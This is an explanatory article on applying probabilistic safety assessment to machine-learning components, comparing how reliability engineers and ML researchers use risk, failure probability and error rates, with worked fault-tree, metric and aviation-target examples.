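# Probabilistic safety assessment of machine-learning models: how reliability engineering and machine learning differ on risk, failure, confidence and uncertainty

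## How does probabilistic safety assessment work, and where does a machine-learning model enter it?

Probabilistic safety assessment (PSA) estimates how often an engineered system will cause harm, and how severe the harm will be, by combining the probabilities of the events that lead to it. Many American engineers call it probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). Nuclear and aerospace engineers developed it for accidents that happen too rarely to estimate their frequency from past cases, and regulators of aircraft, reactors and chemical plants now rely on versions of it.

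In machine learning, a program derives its behaviour from examples instead of from rules that somebody wrote down. Makers of aircraft, trains and cars want to use it for tasks that are hard to write rules for, such as recognising an obstacle on a railway track. If a system contains such a program, a safety assessor has to work out how often the program will fail dangerously. Machine-learning engineers describe their models with numbers they call risk, error probability, confidence and uncertainty. These terms are familiar to safety assessors, but their definitions in machine learning come from statistics. For instance, a safety engineer uses "risk" to mean the frequency and severity of harm, while a machine-learning researcher uses it to mean an average of prediction errors.

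### The Reactor Safety Study

An assessor using PSA asks what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, a history written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), credits these three questions to a 1981 article by John Garrick and Stanley Kaplan. The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) had already made the first full-scale attempt to answer them. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed the study, which took three years and cost about four million dollars.

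Rasmussen's team had to estimate how often a reactor would melt down because nobody could measure it. American commercial reactors of the relevant type had run for some 200 reactor-years without a meltdown, a record that would be unsurprising whether the true frequency was one in 1,000 reactor-years or one in 20,000. So the team broke the accident into smaller events for which data did exist, such as a burst pipe, a stuck valve or an operator's mistake, and used these to calculate a frequency of about one meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the study as the first large-scale use of the fault tree and the event tree, the two diagrams that the method still mostly relies on.

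The study's reception was mixed, in a way that is still typical of PSA. An expert panel under the physicist Hal Lewis reported in 1978 that the methods were sound and belonged in regulation, but that the study understated its uncertainties and its executive summary claimed too much. As Bartel recounts, the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary in January 1979. Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island partially melted after a small loss of coolant. The study had found that this kind of accident mattered far more than engineers had thought.

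### From a hazard to a numerical target

An assessment starts with the possible harm and considers components later. In aviation, the assessor lists the aircraft's functions, asks what would happen if each one stopped or misbehaved, and grades the effect by severity. The grade sets a quantitative safety objective, which is the highest acceptable average probability of that event. The current American figures are in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a Federal Aviation Administration circular on how manufacturers of large aeroplanes can show that their systems are safe enough.

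| Severity | Typical effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Large loss of margins, serious or fatal injury to a few people | 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ |

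These figures are orders of magnitude. The FAA allows a factor of three at the two strictest levels, because data on component failures are seldom precise, and does not require manufacturers to calculate the probability of minor failures. The probabilities are averages over the whole life of every aircraft of the type. If 1,000 aircraft each fly 60,000 hours, the fleet accumulates 6 × 10⁷ hours, and at 10⁻⁹ per hour the expected number of occurrences is 0.06. This is consistent with the verbal definition of that level, which is an event not anticipated during the operational life of the whole fleet.

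The figure of 10⁻⁹ dates from the 1960s, when the British authorities certifying Concorde estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. This gave a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all system failures together. Checking every hazard against a shared total proved impractical, so the authorities assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share, 10⁻⁹ per hour. The FAA has kept the value because aircraft designed to it have proved acceptably safe. Meeting it is never sufficient alone, because the FAA also requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is.

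Outside aviation, the most widely used scheme comes from IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety equipment. It covers devices such as the shutdown valve that closes when pipeline pressure gets too high. Designers assign each safety function one of four safety integrity levels (SILs), and each level has limits in two units.

| SIL | Average probability of dangerous failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
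|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

A failure probability on demand is the chance that a component fails when it is needed. It suits equipment that is mostly idle, which under the standard means at most one demand a year, according to the equipment maker Pepperl+Fuchs. A failure rate is the expected number of failures per unit of exposure, usually per hour, and suits equipment that runs often or continuously. Lundteigen and Rausand give SIL 2 as an example in *Chapter 2. Concepts and Requirements*, lecture slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology. At that level, a shutdown valve must fail less than once in 100 demands, and a continuously running function less than once in about 100 years. Railway signalling often has to reach SIL 4.

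Carmakers use a similar scheme, with grades from A to D based on how badly a failure could injure someone, how often the car is in a situation where that failure matters, and whether the driver could still keep control. Lohn (2020) compares such schemes for AI developers in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* and lists unwanted airbag deployment under grade D, the strictest.

### Fault trees and event trees

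To get a prediction to compare with the target, the assessor can build a fault tree, which works backwards from the unwanted event. The assessor writes that event at the top, asks what could cause it, and repeats the question for each answer until reaching events with known failure rates, called basic events. Gates connect each event to the ones below it. An OR gate means any one of the lower events is enough to cause the upper one, while an AND gate means all of them have to happen. A minimal cut set is a combination of basic events that together cause the top event, with every one of them needed.

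If two independent events have probabilities p₁ and p₂, the AND gate gives p₁ × p₂. The OR gate gives p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂, which is close to p₁ + p₂ when the events are rare. A part with a constant failure rate λ fails within t hours with probability 1 − e^(−λt), or roughly λt when λt is small.

In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025), Pai, a researcher at NASA's Ames Research Center, analyses a system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a part of the airport closed to them. A camera on the aircraft films the way ahead, a neural network detects No Entry signs in the images, and other software decides whether a sign is really there and alerts the crew. Pilots are supposed to see the signs themselves, so loss of the alert is classed as minor, and the target rate is 10⁻³ per flight hour. The example below simplifies the hardware, adds a second computer as a backup,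 and assumes illustrative failure rates and a four-hour flight.

| Basic event | Failures per hour | Probability in one flight |
|---|---|---|
| Camera fails | 10⁻⁵ | 4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Computer 1 fails | 10⁻⁴ | 4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Computer 2 fails | 10⁻⁴ | 4 × 10⁻⁴ |

The top event is "hardware failure leaves the crew without an alert". It happens if the camera fails OR if computer 1 AND computer 2 fail. The AND gate multiplies the two computers' failure probabilities, giving 4 × 10⁻⁴ × 4 × 10⁻⁴ = 1.6 × 10⁻⁷. The OR gate adds the camera's failure probability, for a total of about 4.02 × 10⁻⁵ per flight. Dividing by four hours gives 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ per flight hour, a hundred times better than the target.

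Multiplying the two computers' failure probabilities is valid only if the computers fail independently, and this assumption is where fault trees most often go wrong. Suppose both computers draw on one power supply that fails at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour. The supply is a hundred times more reliable than either computer, yet it disables both with a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁶ per flight, 25 times the probability that both fail independently. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. In the 1960s a contractor for the US Atomic Energy Commission estimated the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident at between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁶ a year. The commission did not believe the estimate, and Bartel reports that officials blamed the error on the difficulty of estimating common-cause failures.

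A design can also be unacceptable even when its total failure probability meets the target. The FAA gives a worked example of a catastrophic failure with seven minimal cut sets. Their probabilities add up to about 2.2 × 10⁻⁹ for a flight of two and a half hours, or 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, which meets the target. But one component can stay broken unnoticed for up to 1,000 hours, so the chance that it is already broken on a given flight reaches 4 in 1,000, above the limit of 1 in 1,000 set by a separate rule.

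An event tree works forwards from an initiating event, branching at each safeguard into success and failure. Suppose that on one flight in 1,000 a distracted crew taxis towards a No Entry sign without seeing it. The first branch is whether the alert sounds. The fault tree gives the probability that it fails as 4.4 × 10⁻⁵, including the shared power supply. The second branch is whether the alerted crew stops in time, with say one failure in 100. Multiplying along the paths gives 10⁻³ × 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ = 4.4 × 10⁻⁸ for an incursion without an alert, and about 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵ for an incursion despite one. More reliable alert hardware would hardly change the total probability of an incursion, since nearly all of it comes from crews that react too late.

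The one-in-100 figure for the crew is the weakest number in that calculation. The NRC study included probabilities for operators' errors, but the FAA does not consider it feasible to quantify flight crews' errors. Instead, it has specialists judge whether the crew can reasonably be expected to act correctly. Assessors were leaving some boxes in the diagram without a number long before machine learning.

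### Why software usually has no number

Software is another of those boxes. The hardware failures in the example are random. They occur unpredictably in time, for instance through wear, and a probability distribution describes them well. A systematic failure follows deterministically from a fault in specification, design or implementation, and recurs whenever the same conditions recur. If a programmer has mixed up feet and metres, every copy of the program goes wrong in the same situation, however long it has been in use. Software does not wear out, so it has no rate of wear. The numerical limits in IEC 61508 accordingly apply only to random hardware failures. To claim a SIL, a manufacturer must also follow prescribed techniques for software and for avoiding systematic faults, and Lundteigen and Rausand stress that a shortfall in either invalidates the claim.

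Aviation assigns each function a development assurance level, from E up to A. The level depends on how severe the function's failure would be, with some allowance for the architecture around it, according to *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, a white paper by French aviation, railway and automotive specialists (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021). The higher the level, the more rigorously the developer must specify, review, test and document the function, so that mistakes are found and corrected before the aircraft flies.

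A team that completes level A software has shown that it worked with great care, but it has not measured a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. Severity determines both the level and the tolerable failure rate, and Lohn prints them side by side, A next to 10⁻⁹ per hour and D next to 10⁻³, to give AI developers a sense of scale. Lohn concedes, however, that treating the levels simply as tolerable failure rates does the standards a disservice. Engineers dispute whether software can have a failure probability at all, and Pai notes that in practice they have applied quantitative objectives only to hardware. For a conventional alerting system, the three-part tree above would therefore be complete, and the argument for the software's safety would rely on its assurance level.

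### What a trained model adds

With a neural network in the system this division of labour stops working, and the reason lies in how developers make one. Most candidates for safety-related use come from supervised learning. The developer collects inputs, here images from taxiing aircraft, and attaches to each a label, the correct answer: "sign" or "no sign". The model is a mathematical function f with adjustable parameters, often millions of them, that turns an image into an answer. A loss function ℓ assigns a number to each discrepancy between the model's answer and the label. In the simplest version it is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, though developers usually train with smoother versions that also register how wrong an answer was. Training means adjusting the parameters so as to make the average loss over the n training examples small:

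(1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

where xᵢ is an image and yᵢ its label.

A model can do well on its training data by memorising them. Developers therefore hold back some labelled examples from training, called the test data, and count the model's mistakes on those. The error rate is the share of test examples the model gets wrong. If the sign detector gets 145 of 10,000 test images wrong, its error rate is 1.45%.

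A trained network nearly always makes some mistakes, however carefully it is developed. Delseny and colleagues list three sources: the chosen type of function may be unable to match the true relation between image and answer, the training data are only a sample of the images that could occur, and the training procedure may not find the best available parameters. A review can find and correct a programmer's slip, but a network that misreads one image in seventy is working as its developers expected. An assessor cannot judge from assurance of the development process alone whether that error rate is acceptable, and Pai expects regulators to demand a quantitative objective for such components in addition to an assurance level. The fault tree then gets a fourth basic event, "network misses the sign", which needs a probability.

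That probability is defined relative to an operational design domain and an operational profile. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions under which a system is designed to work. For the sign detector, it might include paved taxiways, taxiing speeds up to 30 knots, signs up to 85 metres away, and weather from sunshine to moderate fog. The operational profile is the probability distribution of the inputs that the system meets in use within the ODD, which reflects how often there is fog, the sun is low or a sign is dirty. The profile can differ greatly between two airports within the same ODD.

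The overall error rate depends a good deal on how much weight each condition gets. Suppose the detector errs on 1% of clear images and 10% of foggy ones, and 5% of the test images show fog. Its error rate on the test data is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 10% = 1.45%, as above. At an airport where 40% of the images show fog, the same network's error rate is 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 10% = 4.6%.

In 2020, Lohn directly compared the test error of leading image classifiers with the safety levels. The classifiers misread more than one image in 100, an error rate that would meet only the lowest SIL if treated as a probability of failure on demand. At ten images per second, even a rate of 10⁻³ failures per hour would require an accuracy of 99.999997%. But this calculation counts every misread image as a system failure. In the braking example, a sign stays in view for many images, and the software requires several detections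 before it decides. The error rate also includes false alarms, whereas only misses contribute to this top event.

The assessor has a figure of 1.45%, measured on a particular collection of images. For the fault tree, the assessor needs the probability that, during a flight at the airports where the aircraft operates, the network overlooks a sign so persistently that the crew gets no alert. The safety assessment that Pai uses allows that event a probability of at most 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight.

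## Why does "risk" mean different things in the two fields?

To a machine-learning researcher, the sign detector's error rate of 1.45% is an estimate of its risk. A safety engineer uses "risk" to mean how often aircraft will taxi into a closed part of the airport because the alert did not go off, and how bad the consequences will be.

Aviation engineers take their definition of risk from ARP4754A and ARP4761, two guidelines from the standards body SAE on developing civil aircraft and assessing their safety. These documents define safety risk as the combination of how often something occurs and how severe it is. The definition includes no rule for combining the two. In practice, engineers keep them separate by setting a maximum frequency for each severity class.

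Statistical risk is a single number:

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

X is an input, Y its correct answer, f the model and ℓ the loss function. E is the average over all possible pairs of inputs and answers, weighted by their probability. The true distribution of these pairs is unknown, so developers estimate the average with the empirical risk, which is the average loss on a dataset. Under 0-1 loss, which counts 1 for each wrong answer and 0 for each correct one, the empirical risk is the error rate, here 0.0145.

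This number is a loss per image, with no unit of time, and it depends on the developer's choice of loss function. If the developer switches from 0-1 loss to squared loss, the same network gets a different risk on the same images, although the aircraft is as safe as before. Statisticians call the lowest risk that any model could reach the Bayes risk, and it may be above zero. If fog hides a sign completely, an image with a sign can look the same as one without, so every model will get some of these images wrong. An airport can still reduce the safety risk by stopping traffic in dense fog.

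Delseny and colleagues state in a footnote that statistical risk "has no relation with the safety risk". Their white paper, from the French-Canadian research programme DEEL (dependable and explainable learning), lists seven main challenges in certifying systems that use machine learning. The first is probabilistic assessment, which includes the question of whether assessors can adapt PSA to such systems. The chapter is marked as work in progress and leaves the question open.

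The scheme does sort the cases an assessor might face. If a model's errors contribute far more risk than the system is allowed, more careful software engineering will not help, and the designers need an independent safeguard elsewhere in the system. If they contribute far less, ordinary engineering mistakes matter more and the existing standards are enough. If they contribute about as much as is allowed, the developer has to control both the model's errors and engineering mistakes. But to use the scheme, an assessor must already be able to measure the model's errors and the acceptable risk on the same scale.

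"No relation" is also a little too strong. Developers choose the loss function, and they could choose one that measures harm.

### Two detectors with the same error rate

Delseny and colleagues use pedestrian detection to illustrate a problem with most loss functions, which treat missed detections and false detections alike. If a car's camera system misses a pedestrian, the car may hit them. If it detects a pedestrian who is not there, the car brakes unnecessarily, which is also dangerous but much less so.

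Suppose two detectors each make 100 errors in 10,000 frames, and suppose a miss is 100 times as costly as a false alarm.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Missed pedestrians | 10 | 90 |
| False alarms | 90 | 10 |
| Empirical risk under 0-1 loss | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Total cost (miss 100, false alarm 1) | 1,090 | 9,010 |
| Average cost per frame | 0.109 | 0.901 |

The two are equally good by error rate, while B is more than eight times as costly as A.

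Developers have finer measures than the error rate. Recall is the share of real pedestrians that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its alarms that are real. If 1,000 of the frames contain a pedestrian, A has a recall of 99% and a precision of 91.7%, while B has a recall of 91% and a precision of 98.9%. Many benchmarks combine the two measures into an F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is almost the same for A (0.952) and B (0.948). Someone has to decide which mistake matters before picking the measure. *Metrics as an indicator of AI safety*, an article from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, evaluates a traffic-sign classifier by its recall on construction signs, because a motorway autopilot might rely on those signs to determine when to switch off.

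### Putting harm into the loss function

*Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) builds on earlier work in safety engineering to propose a general definition of safety that covers trained models. Under this definition, an unwanted outcome is a harm only if its cost exceeds some threshold, so a badly compressed video does not count. Risk is the expected cost of harm. Safety means reducing both this risk and epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty that comes from lack of knowledge.

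The risk part looks very much like statistical risk, with a loss function that measures human cost. Varshney points out that such a loss function would usually need the input as well as the two answers:

expected harm = E[ℓ(X, f(X), Y)]

The input matters because the same mistake, such as overlooking a pedestrian, can be harmless when the pedestrian is on the far pavement and fatal when they are on the crossing ahead.

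A loss function of this kind changes how a model behaves as well as how it scores. Suppose a blurry image has probability p of showing a pedestrian. With the weights above, the expected loss is 100p for staying silent and 1 − p for raising the alarm. Raising the alarm has the lower expected loss when p is above 1/101, or about 1%. If both errors had equal weight, the threshold would be 50%. A detector trained on the weighted loss would therefore raise the alarm for many shadows, and its unweighted error rate might well get worse.

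Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, consider the explicit loss function a great advantage that machine learning has over fields such as toy safety. Training already minimises a stated quantity, so the developer only has to state the right one. They admit that this is hard. For a system that moves through the physical world, they call it near-impossible to list all the outcomes, and harder still to get people to assign a loss to each. They suggest estimating severity from data instead. Even where the outcomes are few, people may disagree about how bad each one is. In a loan decision, for example, the applicant wants approval, the lender wants repayment, and society may care most about equal treatment.

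### One total or several ceilings

Delseny and colleagues note that even if everyone agreed on the costs, expected harm would still differ from the aviation definition, which relies on levels of severity. The two definitions can lead to opposite verdicts. For example, two aircraft designs might each have one possible failure in each of three severity classes, with assumed costs of 1, 100 and 1,000.

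| Severity | Assumed cost | Ceiling per hour | Design P | Design Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Hazardous | 100 | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁸ |
| Catastrophic | 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁸ |
| Expected cost per hour | | | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ |

Q has the lower expected harm, but its catastrophic failure is ten times as frequent as the FAA allows. P meets every ceiling.

Raising the weight of a catastrophe from 1,000 to a million reduces P's expected loss to well below Q's, at about 1.02 × 10⁻³ per hour, but the ranking can still favor a design that breaks a ceiling. A third design, with no hazardous or catastrophic failures and a major failure once in 1,000 hours, has an expected loss of 10⁻³ per hour. It ranks ahead of P although it exceeds the ceiling for major failures a hundredfold. Other weights would create similar problems, because a sum always lets fewer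 harms of one kind offset more of another, which separate ceilings do not allow. No weighting could express the FAA's ban on catastrophes from a single failure either, because that ban is a requirement on how the aircraft is built.

The argument for the sum is that if it weights each harm correctly, a regulator who chooses P over Q has chosen the more harmful option. The argument for ceilings is that nobody has to decide how many frightened passengers equal one crash. The public does not give every death the same weight anyway. Varshney and Alemzadeh contrast the hundreds of thousands of deaths a year that people accept from motor vehicles with the tens they accept from commercial aircraft.

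The European Union's AI Act has the same ambiguity. It also defines risk as a combination of probability and severity, and *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) shows that different readings of "combination" can lead to different results. The choice of what to count can also change the result. If a chatbot seriously harms someone in one conversation out of a million, its risk per conversation seems tiny, but with ten million conversations a day, it harms ten people a day.

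### The same error in a different system

A cost attached to a model's error also contains a hidden assumption about everything around the model. *R-BED* (2026), a proposed framework for evaluating AI at the level of whole systems, makes this explicit by splitting the expected loss from failures into three factors, an idea it credits to Srivastava and Sah:

expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm, given failure) × E(severity, given harm)

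All three depend on how the system is configured. Suppose the car in the pedestrian detector example also has a radar that catches 99 of every 100 dangerous misses. The average loss from a camera miss then falls from 100 to 1, the same as for a false alarm. Detector A's total loss falls from 1,090 to 100 and detector B's from 9,010 to 100, so the reason for preferring A disappears even though neither network has changed. A detector trained with the old losses would be optimised for the car without the radar.

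*R-BED* also covers harm that occurs without any failure, from misuse or from behaviour the designers intended. A car that correctly brakes for a pedestrian can get hit from behind. A loss function that compares the model's answer with the right answer gives this event zero loss. Safety engineers would include it, since they start from the collision and look for all its causes. The repair therefore works best for comparing versions of a model inside a fixed system whose designers already understand what each kind of error leads to.

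### What averages hide

Expected harm is an average, so it is most informative about large numbers of cases. Varshney contrasts a news website, which can judge its model over billions of clicks, with a medical model that doctors will use on only a few patients. The model might do badly for those particular patients, so their average loss could be far above the statistical risk even if no better model exists. Varshney argues that the maximum error matters more than the average for such uses.

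*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) likewise treats a model as unsafe if its mean error is low but its losses have a heavy upper tail, meaning that very large losses are too common. One measure of the tail is conditional value at risk (CVaR), which comes from finance. At level α, CVaR is the average loss over the worst fraction 1 − α of cases. It equals the mean at α = 0 and approaches the largest possible loss as α approaches 1. Developers can train a model to minimise CVaR instead of the mean.

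A hypothetical detector C makes only one error in 10,000 frames, but in that frame it misses a group of people while the car is moving at high speed, for a loss of 1,090. The table compares C with A and B in the original car, without the radar.

| Detector | Mean loss | Worst 100 frames (α = 0.99) | Worst 10 frames (α = 0.999) | Worst frame (α = 0.9999) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 10 misses, 90 false alarms | 0.109 | 10.9 | 100 | 100 |
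| B: 90 misses, 10 false alarms | 0.901 | 90.1 | 100 | 100 |
| C: one very severe miss | 0.109 | 10.9 | 109 | 1,090 |

The mean does not distinguish A from C. Neither does CVaR at 0.99, because it averages C's one disaster over 100 frames. CVaR at 0.9999 clearly separates A from C but not A from B, although B overlooks nine times as many pedestrians as A. An assessor would need CVaR at several levels, and might then prefer to list how often each severity occurs.

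CVaR is also limited by the data. A 10,000-frame test set will almost certainly contain no example of an event that aviation permits once in a billion hours, so the worst frames in the set provide little information about that event.

Varshney borrows another remedy from structural engineers, who build bridges to carry more than the expected load. The symbol θ represents something the developer does not know, such as the share of foggy images at a future airport. For each possible value of θ, the developer calculates how much worse each candidate model performs than the best model for that value, as a ratio or a difference. The developer then chooses the model whose largest gap is smallest. This protects against an unfavorable value of θ, but only if the developer anticipated that fog could vary.

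Averages can hide danger in aviation too, because a fleet can meet its limits on average risk while a few aircraft fly with an undetected fault that leaves them one failure away from disaster. After accidents and incidents involving such faults, the FAA kept the average limits and added a separate requirement. Its *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a revision of the rules for large aeroplanes, limits the likelihood of a catastrophe from two failures when either could have gone undetected for more than one flight.

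### Metrics that weight errors by danger

Many evaluations still do not record severity. According to *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), only 36 of 210 AI safety benchmarks distinguish levels of harm, and 14 of those give a principled justification for the levels.

Researchers on automated driving have gone further, because they can use physics and accident statistics to estimate the consequences of missing an object. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk et al., 2025; first presented in 2020) contains a street scene in which a detector finds five of nine objects, with 100% precision and 56% recall. The safety score is 0 because one of the missed objects is a cyclist whom the car could hit at a speed that would probably be fatal.

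Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, developed this approach. They give each object a criticality between 0 and 1, based mainly on how soon it could collide with the car, and a severity between 0 and 1, based on statistical models of injuries. They multiply the two to get the object's weight. The worst miss then counts sixteen times and the next worst four times, so that many good detections cannot easily make up for one dangerous miss. In one simulated scene, the system overlooks a car approaching a junction from the left. Over 28 frames, the safety score for objects falls from 0.74 to 0.04, while F1 stays between 0.76 and 0.93. The team used statistical models of sensors instead of trained detectors, so the experiment shows how the score behaves but does not measure how safe any real detector is.

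The severity scale is another reason such a score cannot go into a safety calculation. For a 40-year-old pedestrian, the formula that Gamerdinger and colleagues use gives a probability of death of about 5% at 50 km/h and 47% at 70 km/h. They convert these probabilities to severity scores of 0.64 and 0.79, so the score rises by less than a quarter while the probability of death rises more than ninefold. That is acceptable for ranking errors, but multiplying the score by a frequency would not give an expected number of deaths. Criticality cannot serve as that frequency, because it describes how urgently the car needs to see an object now, not how often such situations arise.

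In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) measure misses and false alarms separately, both in physical units. For a missed object, they calculate the hardest braking the car would need to avoid it. For a false alarm, they calculate how much speed the car would lose by braking for the phantom object. They tested three perception systems on two public driving datasets, and 65% to 93% of the errors fell below their thresholds for a critical error.

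Ranking the systems by their number of errors could also put them in the wrong order. On one dataset, a system called AB3DMOT reported 36,239 phantom cars and another, CenterPoint, reported 40,172. But AB3DMOT's phantoms lasted longer and caused a greater total loss of speed, 60,242 metres per second against 39,955 for CenterPoint. BEVFusion, which combines a camera with a laser scanner, had phantoms that caused a loss of only 4,723 metres per second, but it missed more real cars than either of the others, and avoiding those cars needed the most total braking. Kaul and colleagues do not merge the results into one score, so readers can still see the trade-off between fewer phantoms and fewer misses.

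However, their method does not account for lanes or road layout. On the same dataset, roughly 90% of the missed cars that it rated critical were not in the vehicle's path, and many were probably on the other side of the road. The researchers recommend using the metrics to find errors worth examining, but advise against using them for safety certification. An assessor would also need to know the number of remaining dangerous misses per hour of driving, which these totals over recorded scenes do not provide.

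## Can a trained model have a probability of failure?

An assessor completing the fault tree for the sign detector has to assign a probability to the event "network misses the sign". Many safety engineers would object that no such probability exists. A trained network is a fixed program that will miss the same sign in the same image every time, so its failures are systematic, and engineers do not normally assign rates to systematic failures.

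Engineers had argued for decades about whether ordinary software can have a probability of failure. The question is more urgent for trained models, because careful development does not remove their errors.

### The case for giving no number

DO-178C, the main guideline for airborne software, warns that meeting an assurance level does not give software a failure rate that assessors could use like a hardware failure rate. Lohn quotes a passage from MIL-STD-882E, the US Department of Defense's system safety standard, that calls determining the failure probability of a single software function "difficult at best" and rules out basing it on historical data.

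The DO-178C committee rejected failure rates derived from assurance levels. It also declined to give guidance on predicting reliability from facts about development, such as code structure or how quickly testers find defects, because it did not trust the available methods. Engineers often read more into DO-178C than its wording supports, but neither decision rules out that finished software, used under known conditions, fails with some regular frequency.

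Many reliability models treat each run of a program as a Bernoulli trial, an event with two possible outcomes and the same chance of success every time, like a coin toss. Daniels and Tudor (2022) argue in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* that programs rarely behave like this. Suppose a program adds one to a counter on each run, and the counter cannot go above 65,535. The first 65,535 runs succeed and the next one fails. Similarly, a program that cannot handle 29 February and starts on 1 March 2016 will run correctly for 35,040 hours, then fail on 29 February 2020.

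They would rather have developers prove mathematically that a program meets its specification, and Tudor's company sells a tool for this. They also point out that in nearly 30 years, investigators had not attributed the loss of any airliner in passenger service to software that was developed under the existing guideline and failed to implement its requirements. That record is impressive, but it is a count of failures in operation, and the two distrust this kind of evidence when a manufacturer offers it for one program.

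Khlaaf (2023) extends the objection to machine learning in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, arguing that fault trees and similar hardware techniques will not uncover the design problems behind a trained model's systematic failures. Khlaaf recommends assessing the hazards of the whole system with a framework like MIL-STD-882E. Such frameworks still use likelihoods, and Khlaaf's own example gives harmful bias in a language model's output a likelihood between 10⁻³ and 10⁻¹. So the objection is to failure rates for components, partly because they are of limited use to developers. A developer cannot learn from an error rate of 1.45% that fog is causing the errors. But an assessor can look for causes and still need to know how often the failure happens.

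### Randomness in the model or in its inputs

Jens Braband of the train manufacturer Siemens Mobility and Hendrik Schäbe of the certification company TÜV Rheinland take the opposite view in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). They argue that a trained model is a statistical model, and compare training to fitting a straight line through a set of points. A fitted line can mislead. The statistician Francis Anscombe constructed four datasets with almost identical summary statistics, but an ordinary straight-line fit suits only one of them. In the others, the points follow a curve, or a single unusual point determines the line. Assessors of a trained model would therefore have to check that the type of model suits the problem, that the data represent real use, and that the developer has a way to detect outliers.

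A model that passes these checks will still make errors. Braband and Schäbe describe a system that sorts objects into "left" and "right" using one measurement. Suppose, for illustration, that the measurement averages 0 for left objects and 4 for right objects, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. The best dividing line is at 2, and about 2.3% of each group still falls on the wrong side.

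In practice the developer also has to estimate the dividing line from examples, and different examples would give a slightly different line. Braband and Schäbe conclude that the system's decisions are random. In their view, assessors should treat its errors like random hardware failures and count them toward the same limit on failures, which leaves less of that limit for the electronics.

Their account of the randomness fits the training process better than the finished product. If a developer trained the sign detector twice on different samples, the two networks would misread different images. But a manufacturer would normally train one network and install identical copies in every aircraft, and none of those copies behaves randomly. The variation comes from the next object to be sorted, or the next image from the camera.

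Pai puts the randomness there. The network stays deterministic, and its failures stay systematic. Let e(x) be 1 if the network answers input x incorrectly and 0 if it answers correctly, and let Pr(x) be the probability that x is the next input. Pai then defines

P(failure) = Σₓ e(x) × Pr(x)

where the sum runs over all possible inputs. In words, the probability of failure is the total probability of the inputs that the network gets wrong.

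Suppose there are a million possible images and the network misreads five of them. If all the images are equally likely, the probability of failure is 5 × 10⁻⁶. At another airport, each of those five images might have a probability of 10⁻³, perhaps because they show a sign near the main taxiway. The same network, misreading the same five images, would then have a probability of failure of 5 × 10⁻³, which is a thousand times higher.

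A deterministic model can still have a probability of failure, because the assessor does not know which images it will receive. The probability describes how often images that the model fails on will occur. Someone who knew the next image and had already tested the network on it could predict the result with certainty.

### The same quantity as statistical risk

Pai also proves that this probability equals the statistical risk under 0-1 loss, which machine-learning researchers already try to estimate. Under that loss, each pair of an input x and a correct answer y contributes e(x), so the risk is

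R(f) = Σ over x and y of e(x) × Pr(x, y)

Since e(x) does not depend on y, it can move outside the sum over y:

R(f) = Σₓ e(x) × [Σ over y of Pr(x, y)]

The sum in brackets adds up the probabilities of every pair that contains x, which gives the probability of x itself. So

R(f) = Σₓ e(x) × Pr(x) = P(failure)

The proof is short because the two fields' definitions were already nearly the same. The resulting probability doesn't account for how severe a failure is, but it can be used in a fault tree if it is calculated on the relevant inputs. For the missing alert, Pai considers only images that contain a sign, so every error is a miss. Suppose that 2,000 of the 10,000 test images contain a sign, and that 60 of the 145 errors are misses. The estimated probability of a miss is then 60/2,000, or 3%, about twice the overall error rate of 1.45%.

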